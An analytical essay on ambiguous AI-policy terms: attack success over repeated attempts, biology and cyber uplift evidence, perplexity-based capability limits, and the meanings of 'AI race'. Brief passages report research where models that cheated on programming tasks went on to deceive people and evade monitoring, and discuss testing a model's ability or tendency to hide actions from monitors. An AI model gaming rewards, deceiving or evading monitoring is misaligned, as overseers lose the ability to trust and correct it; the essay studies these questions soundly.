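If a model succeeds at a task on 2% of attempts, it has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The claim that "the model can do it" is therefore true for practical purposes when a patient attacker can recognise success, though it is false by almost any standard for a user who asks once.

The attacker's advantage from getting many answers depends on being able to tell which ones work. If 2% of answers are good, someone who gets 100 and has to pick one at random still has only a 2% chance of picking a good one. An attacker can often test attack code on a copy of the target and see within seconds whether it worked. Checking a laboratory procedure may take weeks, so a hundred candidate procedures are much less useful than a hundred candidate programs.

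How much a 2% success rate matters also depends on the consequences of failed attempts. Suppose each failure has a 5% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. The chance of succeeding before that happens is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 29%, even if the attacker is willing to keep trying indefinitely.

The 2% has to be the success rate over repeated attempts at the *same* task. A model that solves one task out of 50 also scores 2%, but it might solve that task every time and the other 49 never, in which case another hundred attempts at any of the 49 would also fail.

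Testers can also miss a capability by chance. If they make 50 attempts with a model that succeeds 2% of the time, they have a 36% chance of seeing no successes. They might then report that the model can't do the task, even though an attacker who made more attempts could succeed.

We can apply the conditional analysis to both the user and the attacker if we specify whether the capability belongs to the model or to a system built around it. The model alone doesn't reliably succeed. A system that runs the model a hundred times and uses a checker to pick out the successes comes much closer. A developer who announces that the model "cannot" do something usually means the model alone, but a security team needs to know what the system can do.

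### Evidence from biology and cybersecurity

Models now beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models help beginners do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, on tasks that represent the core steps of recreating a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

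The results of the written tests and the trial are consistent, because the tests measured what the models know and the trial measured uplift. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks leave out hands-on skill. Benchmarks also leave out whether a novice can elicit what the model knows. Experts in prompting usually do the eliciting in a benchmark, while the novices in the trial had to do it themselves during a long and unfamiliar job.

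The trial doesn't rule out uplift, because so few people finished in either group that it could have missed a modest effect. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). The trial also used models from mid-2025, so its result is a poor guide to what novices could do with the models of December 2026.

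Cybersecurity raises a different problem, because "cyber capabilities" covers several skills. Finding a flaw in a program, for example, is a different skill from using it to break in. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. IAPS's policy brief *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports, in a single sentence, "significant advances" in discovering flaws, exploiting them and automating attacks.

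Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence that June and assessed finding flaws separately from exploiting them. It found a real jump in exploiting flaws, which put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Organisations with access to Mythos had reported many more flaws, but spending on the search had also surged. As the 2% example suggests, more attempts would turn up more flaws even if the model were no better at finding them.

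The distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them affects policy, because defenders can fix a flaw once somebody finds it, whereas a working exploit is mostly useful to attackers. An official who hears only that a model has strong cyber capabilities can't tell how much it would help to give more defenders access to it.

People also disagreed about Mythos because they had different conditions in mind. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But as Quinn reports for the news site Digit, the institute could not determine whether Mythos could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. A critic quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* asked under what conditions the model had found flaws and what role humans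 had played.

Fox reports in *5 Takes on Mythos* that others said small open models could do similar things "with the right setup". The setup might supply much of the skill. If it includes telling the small model which part of a program to look at, somebody else has already done much of the work of finding the flaw. The sceptics could then be right that the small model can recognise the flaw but wrong that it can do what Mythos did.

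### "Capabilities research" and "safety research"

"Capabilities" also refers to a kind of work. People in AI safety distinguish *capabilities research*, which makes systems better at tasks, from *safety research*, which is meant to make them less dangerous. They use this distinction to decide which projects to fund and sometimes which jobs to refuse. Critics relied on it when they complained that teaching GPT to follow instructions was capabilities work presented as alignment.

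*Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether benchmarks reflect this contrast. For dozens of models, it compared scores on safety benchmarks with general knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used in training. Many of the safety scores had a strong positive correlation with both. A developer could therefore train a larger model, get a better safety score and present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing. The paper proposed defining AI safety, for research purposes, as a set of goals that are "empirically separable" from general advances in capabilities.

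That definition suits a funder who wants to avoid paying for improvements that would happen anyway, but it suits a customer less well. If a model makes fewer false statements because it has learned more facts, it misleads its users less, whether or not anyone did safety research. So a benchmark can be a poor measure of progress in safety research and still provide some evidence of how safe a product is.

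Since then it has become harder to sort the work by what researchers are doing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning, one stage of training, teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Reinforcement learning can also make a model less safe. A column on the Chinese site Sina describes Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. Fixing a faulty programming exercise may therefore improve both the model's code and its honesty.

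Measuring capabilities has also become a large part of safety work, since developers can't set safeguards for dangers they haven't looked for. But publishing the measurements can help rivals. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released internal figures for a safety proposal in November 2026, he conceded that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Asking what a particular result changes, and for whom, is more informative than asking whether it came from safety or capabilities research.

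### Perplexity as a limit for the laboratories

Pachocki (2026) tries to fix the meaning of "capability" with a number. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of text. He therefore wants laboratories to compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The laboratories would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until people got better at understanding and monitoring AI.

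Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in a test passage, we note the probability p that the model gave it after seeing the tokens before it. If the passage has N tokens, t₁ to t_N, then:

L = −(1/N) × [ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln p(t_N | t₁ … t_N₋₁)]

perplexity = e^L

L is the *log-perplexity*, also called the cross-entropy loss. If a model gives the two tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, meaning that on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

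*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on OpenAI's scale, GPT-3.5 has a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and more recent models less than 0.8. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. Perplexity is supposed to track general capability, a single level that rises as models improve, but a biosecurity official can't use it to predict which particular things a model at 0.69 will be able to do.

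On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, put the proposal in broader terms. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman described perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ" and said that the limits could loosen as human abilities grow. But the formula doesn't refer to people, so the laboratories would need a separate argument that some value of L corresponds to a given distance above human ability, and they would have to revise it if people's abilities changed. The post also didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

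Even the number needs a more exact definition. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1/4. If the first treats it as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the second splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Anthropic would then seem closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that this isn't hard to adjust for, and they are right, since laboratories can divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also all have to use the same test passages.

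Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But he also gave three reasons why loss is not enough as the basis for a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out.

His main objection is that the measure misses reinforcement learning. Pachocki's perplexity comes from *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. These are Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models, with exact losses from the Sina column:

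| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable by this index. The index is Anthropic's version of one that Epoch AI developed. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it uses a method from exam design to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The index also reduces capability to one number, but it measures the finished model.

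Kaplan's second objection is that laboratories could easily worsen a model's perplexity score without weakening the model. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some real text a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable. Manheim thinks that perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives. He grants that a laboratory willing to sabotage its own score could game it easily, so the limit would need inspectors with access to the model.

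Third, limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier stage. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. He fitted a line to data from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting a model's score on Epoch's index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading laboratories, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once companies could put their effort only into other improvements,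 and in that case the cap would slow them even less. Halving the pace might still be very useful to people who want time to improve monitoring.

Some of the dispute between Pachocki and Kaplan disappears if we avoid the word "capability". They agree that loss provides useful information about a model after pretraining, and Pachocki always wanted "other measurements" too. They still disagree about whether surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, as Pachocki holds. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining. This supports Kaplan. But pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, and Pachocki may be right about the models that a limit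 would affect. Either way, perplexity has an advantage over the computing-power thresholds in many laws because it reflects efficiency gains that computing power doesn't.

Kaplan wants to track three more things alongside loss: the overall capability of the finished model, how far AI is speeding up AI research, and evasion of monitoring. 凤凰网 describes the last as a model's ability (能力) to evade monitoring, while the Sina column describes it as a tendency (倾向). The two need different tests. To measure the ability, testers would instruct the model to hide what it was doing and check whether the monitors caught it. To measure the tendency, they would give it ordinary work and check whether it hid anything unprompted. A limit on the ability could stop a model that has never tried to hide anything, while a model that behaves well only because it has noticed the test could stay within a limit on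 the tendency.

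## The different contests called the "AI race"

Anyone who proposes a limit on how capable models may become, as Pachocki did, will soon hear that the United States is in a race with China and can't afford to slow down. Whether that is a good objection depends on what the two countries are racing for. People use "AI race" for at least four contests:

| Sense | Who competes | What winning means |
|---|---|---|
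| race1 | AI companies | Having the best model |
| race2 | States | Gaining the most from AI economically, at home and through exports |
| race3 | Armed forces | Having AI-enabled weapons and intelligence that beat the other side's |
| race4 | States or companies | Building AGI or superintelligence first and using it to dominate everyone else for good |

David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", meant race2 when he said America would be winning if 80% of the world used its "tech stack" (chips, data centres, models and standards). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth meant race3 when he wrote of a military AI race in which "speed wins". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, meant race4 when he warned in a 2024 essay that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" could refer to any of the four.

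Others divide the contests differently. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five. They separate economic adoption at home from the contest to supply the rest of the world, and add a "race to the bottom", in which both countries cut corners on safety.

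Only race4 has a finish line. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify it as a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". By contrast, they write, "there is no GDP race". Countries compete to grow, but no level of output ends the contest, and a country that falls behind can catch up later.

### How the phrase spread

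Talk of an AI race took off in 2017. Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world" (CNAS, *Killer Apps*, 2019), and China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In a paper dated that November, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh observed that people were using race rhetoric "sometimes in a military context, but also more broadly". Their examples came from different contests, as companies were competing for a small pool of researchers while states were announcing national ambitions. They also distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of being in one.

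Several early commentators thought "arms race" was too narrow. A piece in Defense One (2018) pointed out that AI affects national competitiveness far beyond the armed forces. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races rather than one, since AI is more like electricity than a battleship. In slides for a 2019 talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh listed "many different competitions" and treated a possible race to AGI separately.

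American officials kept talking about a race but changed what they meant by winning it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this change through two administrations. Key officials under President Biden came to fear that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance, so they tried to keep advanced chips from China. Several of Trump's officials doubted that AGI was near and took winning to mean that the world would run on American technology. In May 2025 Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. That December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second most powerful AI chip to approved customers in China.

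The White House's action plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", mixes several senses in a few lines. It predicts that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits, which is mostly race2 with some race3. It also compares the contest with the space race, which had a clear winner once Americans stood on the Moon. An ecosystem can always get larger, so a contest to have the largest one has no comparable end point.

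The best-known critics of the phrase "AI race" dispute different claims. Ó hÉigeartaigh's "The Most Dangerous Fiction", in circulation by 2025, disputes the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, calling it "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Colin Kahl's "The Myth of the AI Race" (Foreign Affairs, January 2026) rejects the idea of a single contest. Kahl expects the United States to lead in the most advanced models while China gains ground in spreading cheaper ones and putting AI into machines and factories. Arbel and Tokson's "The AI Race Isn't Real" (May 2026) rejects the idea that anyone can win.

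So someone who calls the AI race a myth may be denying that China wants superintelligence, that there is only one contest, or that the contest can end. Kahl and Mitre had already described five separate races in 2025, so the myth in Kahl's later title is that there is a single race. If we avoid the word "race", Ferguson can agree with Arbel and Tokson that companies and governments are competing hard under few rules. They may still disagree about how long a lead would last, but we can't tell from their titles.

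### The argument from the race

People who oppose safety rules because of the race usually rely on something like this argument:

1. The United States is in an AI race with China.
2. The winner of the AI race will gain lasting dominance.
3. Safety rules would slow the United States down and could cost it the race.
4. Therefore the United States can't afford safety rules.

Few people spell all of this out. Vice President Vance came close when he worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Sam Altman's position was milder and left room for some rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that he asked senators in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

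Subscripting lets us check each premise in each sense:

| Sense | Is the US racing China? | Would the winner's dominance last? | Would safety rules slow the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| race1, best model | Yes, through its companies | Probably not | Yes, if they delay releases |
| race2, economic gains | Yes | Probably not | Some would, but others could attract customers |
| race3, military systems | Yes | Doubtful | Only rules that reach military systems |
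| race4, AGI or superintelligence | Unclear, because China may not be trying | Possibly | Probably |

Dominance in race1 is unlikely to last because knowledge about models spreads to competitors. Arbel and Tokson give several examples. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Companies can also train a model on a rival's outputs, which is called *distillation*. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

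Some technological leads do last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that make advanced chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead because they have factories, capital and skills that nobody can download. An American lead in computing power could therefore outlast a lead in AI models.

Arbel and Tokson see few network effects (where a product becomes more useful as more people use it) in race2, so customers can switch to a cheaper model. Safety rules may not hurt much here either. Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that China regulates its AI industry heavily, yet Chinese models have spread around the world.

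A lead in race3 is hard to measure. James Lewis notes in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that governments in earlier arms races could count battleships or missiles, whereas AI is mostly a commercial software tool. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win such a race for good only by using its lead to conquer or permanently disable its rival, which is not what most people mean by "winning the race". Graylin reports that US military certification of a model can take more than a year. Lifting safety rules on companies would not shorten that delay.

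The argument from the race therefore relies on different meanings of "race". Premise 1 is clearly true of the first three contests, but premise 2 is plausible only for race4. If "race" means race4 throughout, the argument needs evidence that China is in that race too, and a further premise that losing would be worse than the risks of going faster.

### When speeding up pays

Suppose the United States has a 50% chance of winning if it keeps its safety rules and 70% if it drops them. Dropping them also adds a 5% risk of a disaster that costs 200, in the same units as the prize, V. The expected gain from dropping the rules is:

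(0.70 − 0.50) × V − 0.05 × 200 = 0.2V − 10

If the prize is lasting dominance, worth 100, the gain from speeding up is 20 − 10 = 10, so the United States should speed up. If the prize is a temporary lead in sales, worth 20, the gain is 4 − 10 = −6, so it should keep its rules. The two options are equally good when the prize is worth 50. These figures are invented, but they show how two officials could agree about every risk and still give opposite advice because they have different contests in mind.

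An official may also be unsure what the prize is. Suppose it is worth 100 with probability p and 20 otherwise. The expected prize is then 20 + 80p, which exceeds 50 if p is more than 37.5%. With these figures, an official who thinks lasting dominance is merely possible should keep the rules, but one who thinks it is about as likely as not should drop them.

Two of the assumptions favour speeding up. The first is that a disaster does the same damage in both cases, although losing control of a superintelligence would presumably be far worse than a failed product. If the damage is 400, speeding up to win a prize of 100 gains nothing. The second is that China doesn't react. If China also speeds up and the odds return to 50%, the United States has taken on the 5% risk without improving its odds and loses 10, whatever the prize is worth.

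Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to account for China's reaction. On the view they criticise, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't race and 2 instead of 0 if it does. Yet both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

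After counting the risks of war and of losing control, they lower the payoff from 2 to 1 for each country when both race. This makes an agreement more valuable but doesn't change either country's best choice, because 1 is still better than the 0 a country gets by letting its rival win. The best choice would change only if the payoff fell below 0. They think it might, if the race could end in human extinction, but their main point is that a country can use deterrence and cooperation to influence whether its rival races.

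Graylin prefers a *stag hunt*, in which two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too, so trust can solve the problem. In Graylin's version, the stag is superintelligence, and the United States is foolishly hunting it alone while China collects hares, such as AI in factories. But Graylin doesn't show that one country can't build superintelligence by itself. The stag hunt fits better if the stag is *safe* superintelligence and neither country would gain by racing while the other held back.

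The length of the race also matters. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race for AI supremacy, found that the time needed to achieve supremacy is crucial, as are the risks of setbacks and of punishment for unsafe behaviour. A rule that suits a race lasting decades may not suit one that could end in two years.

### The case for a decisive lead

A defender of the race argument can accept that there are four contests but argue that race4 is important enough to decide the policy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the reasoning, which it calls the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, once AI systems can do most AI research, the supply of human researchers no longer limits progress. The leader's systems then improve themselves faster than the follower's, and the gap grows. The leader uses its systems to develop weapons and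 defences that could neutralise even a nuclear-armed rival, and can then stop every other AI programme by force or threat.

People who accept this reasoning worry about a lead of a few months because the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability as progress speeds up. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If capability, on some scale, doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.2 times as capable as the follower's. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, they are eight times as capable. Aschenbrenner thought that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that a temporary lead might become a durable advantage.

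Arbel and Tokson say self-improvement might produce a durable lead, but they doubt that it would compound in this way. Returns to research usually diminish, and chips, factories and electricity could become bottlenecks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the leader might need to be far ahead, say at level 30 when its rival is at level 15, and would have trouble keeping that lead. They rate AI companies' security at about 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 can stop the most determined operations by well-resourced states. A rival could steal the model or, if it expected to lose, sabotage or bomb the data centres.

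Experts also disagree about whether AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence, as Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) shows. In it, James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. These objections suggest that a decisive lead would be harder to get, but they don't rule it out. A government could still reasonably give it some probability, which is why the 37.5% in the example matters.

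The dominance doctrine also assumes that the winner can control what it builds. If it can't, winning the race would bring disaster instead of dominance. Aschenbrenner answered that a "healthy lead" would give the United States time to make the technology safe. That is a reason to want a lead, but it contradicts the conclusion that there is no time to spare for safety. The argument also gets weaker as the lead shrinks.

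Another defence is that the competition is real, whatever people call it. Many critics accept this. Lewis thinks China believes it must surpass the United States, and Graylin warns against naivety about Chinese ambitions. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, goes further and calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for these two countries, but not for others. Späth also describes a "rubber-band" pattern, in which open models catch up with the best ones within months. If that continues, it is hard to see what the winner would gain. Späth expects companies to try to stop this catching up by protecting their models better, so the winner's gain may depend on whether they succeed.

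### What China is trying to do, and how far behind it is

The public evidence suggests that China's government is competing mainly in race2. Its most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The strategy focuses on using AI across industry to support economic growth and respond to an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but doesn't commit to a particular approach. The state also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a large government AGI project would probably require.

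Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine that outperforms people at everything. An American who reads "AGI" in a translated speech may therefore think the speaker has joined race4.

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that AGI is their aim, but their companies have far less money behind them than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke concluded that a race to AGI was under way, but that it was between American companies.

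Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reached a similar view in October, writing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They point out that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington's willingness to sell chips to China is odd for a government in a race to the death.

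These sources are less independent than they look. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues also quote. However, China specialists at the Carnegie Endowment and Brookings interpret Chinese policy in much the same way. A greater weakness is that all of these sources rely mostly on public information. A secret programme would not appear in a Five-Year Plan, and a government that is not racing now could start. But people who claim that such a programme exists should have to provide evidence. Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

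The size of the gap also depends on which contest is being measured. In spring 2026, Graylin put the American lead in frontier models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. In January, Kahl had judged that the best American and Chinese models hardly differed for many practical purposes, such as translating documents or writing routine code.

The United States is much further ahead in computing power. Kahl estimates that American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese companies about 10%. China leads in factories, where it accounts for 54% of new industrial robots worldwide, by Graylin's figures. The question "Who is ahead in the AI race?" therefore has no single answer, and a lobbyist can pick whichever contest makes America's position look most alarming.

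### Does the word help to create the race?

Critics often argue that talk of a race is self-fulfilling. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes an essay collection in which Verity Harding, formerly of DeepMind, makes this argument. Arbel and Tokson use "hyperstition" to mean a belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. They have in mind what international relations scholars call a *security dilemma*. One country invests because it fears falling behind, the other sees this as a threat and invests too, and each then has better evidence that the race is real.

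The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence that the word "race" triggers it. Transformer reports that at a Shanghai meeting in 2025, a Chinese participant said the American action plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is direct testimony, but from only one person. According to Graylin, export controls have pushed China to develop its own chips. They would probably have done so even if Washington had described them in neutral language, though the word may have contributed by making the controls easier to adopt.

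Timing counts against the strongest version of the claim. Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, yet the critics who call the prophecy self-fulfilling also say that China still isn't racing to AGI. They could answer that the prophecy takes time, or that it has already pushed American companies to race. Rendall and colleagues make the more careful claim that China *may* feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. It would help to know whether Chinese officials cite American talk of a race, or only American actions, when they ask for more money or fewer rules.

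### What to say instead

Lewis wants people to drop "arms race" altogether, noting that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago. The obvious substitute, "competition", doesn't imply a finish line, but it is just as ambiguous about what the competitors want. "We are in a competition with China" could still refer to any of the four contests, and someone could still use it in premise 1.

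Arbel and Tokson propose the term "leadership", by which they mean American AI that is more useful, reliable and safe, not just more powerful. This is close to what Stevenson called a persuasive definition, since it keeps the word's appeal while changing what counts as leading. Their policy may well be right, but the word won't ensure that it is adopted, because most listeners would probably hear "AI leadership" as a politer name for winning. Politicians already use "lead" to mean "be ahead", as President Biden did when he said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI.

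The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, prefers to speak of needing to "win the AI future". Wang wants a term that covers electricity, manufacturing and the spread of AI through the economy as well as good models, and sees no clear end point. The phrase widens the goal, but "win" still suggests that somebody else must lose.

Harding and Graylin both recommend the space race as a better model, Harding for its diplomacy and Graylin for its useful inventions. The White House chose the same comparison because America won it. Since both sides can use the analogy, it is unlikely to clarify the debate.

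Naming the contest and the prize is more useful. A listener who hears "We are competing with China to sell AI chips to the Gulf states" knows what is at stake and roughly what losing would mean. "We must build superintelligence before China does, because the first country to have it could rule the rest" is far more alarming, but a listener can ask whether China is trying to build it and whether a three-month lead would be enough to dominate other countries. "Race" is a reasonable word for this second contest if the speaker is prepared to defend the claim that building superintelligence first would be decisive.

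## How to judge whether an ambiguous word misled policy

People who oppose safety laws because of the race with China often equivocate on "race", but a bad argument doesn't always mislead anyone. Officials may ignore it, or repeat it in favour of something they had already decided to do. To show that an ambiguous word misled a decision, we need evidence for four conditions:

1. The record shows people using the word in two senses.
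2. The argument for the decision works only if it runs those senses together.
3. The decision-makers relied on that argument.
4. They would probably have decided differently if they had kept the senses apart.

A reader can check the first two conditions in the texts, by marking each sense of the word with a subscript and testing each premise. The third is about what persuaded people. An advertisement that makes the argument shows only what the advertiser hoped would work. A legislator giving the argument as the reason for a vote is better evidence, and so is a draft that changes after somebody makes the argument.

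The fourth condition is the hardest to establish because it concerns what the decision-makers would have done if they had understood the word as intended. Suppose a city council sells an old library after a surveyor calls it "unsafe". The surveyor meant that it lacked a fire exit, which would be cheap to add, but the councillors thought it might fall down, and several said so when they voted. The first three conditions hold. But if the council was short of money and had been looking for a buyer for a year, it would probably have sold the library anyway.

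Since we can't rerun the vote, we can ask whether the councillors wanted to sell before anyone mentioned safety, and whether their other reasons would have been enough. It also helps to know how evenly they were divided, because a word that sways a few people can change the result only if the vote is close. If there isn't enough evidence to judge any one of the conditions, the verdict should be "not shown", which is weaker than saying that the word made no difference.

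### Experiments on wording

Unlike historians, researchers can give similar people the same facts in different words. In the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city and asked what the city should do. The crime figures were identical, but half the students read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and half that it was a "virus infecting" it. Among those who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed social reforms, such as better schools.

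In a second experiment, with 253 people recruited online, the two versions differed by a single word, and the figures were 71% and 54%. The word affected answers only when it was part of the description of crime. When people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a neutral version, the two groups gave almost the same answers.

Only 3% of the students said the metaphor influenced their answer, and most cited the statistics. In a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the metaphors influenced even people who couldn't remember them. If officials are like these participants, we won't learn much about the third or fourth condition by asking them whether a word persuaded them.

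Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, tried to reproduce the effect in four experiments and found no effect of the metaphor. They added a version that called crime a "problem", to see which metaphor was influencing people, and versions without phrases that might support the metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened". The first three experiments had about 250 people each, too few to rule out a small effect, so the fourth had 1,026. Two of the experiments also asked for people's views beforehand. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word they read.

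The dispute that followed was partly about a change of meaning. People in these later studies ranked a list of policies, and Steen and colleagues had counted "neighborhood watch programs" as enforcement, as the original researchers once did. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, asked people to rate the policies again. The rating for neighbourhood watches had fallen from 59 in 2011 to 37 in 2014, on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). They recoded that option as reform and pooled the largest of the four experiments with a new one of their own. Now 34.0% chose enforcement after "beast" and 29.6% after "virus", a gap in the direction they expected.

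Recoding an answer after a failed replication invites suspicion, so the researchers also ran a test without that answer as an option. Among 521 people who chose between street patrols and school reform, 61.0% of those who read "beast" chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read "virus". That gap is less than half the one in the first study, and much smaller than the gap between Republicans (70.7%) and Democrats (48.8%). The researchers report a statistically significant effect, but they tested whether more than half of all the answers matched the metaphor. If we compare the two groups directly, using the reported percentages, a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time even if the metaphor had no effect.

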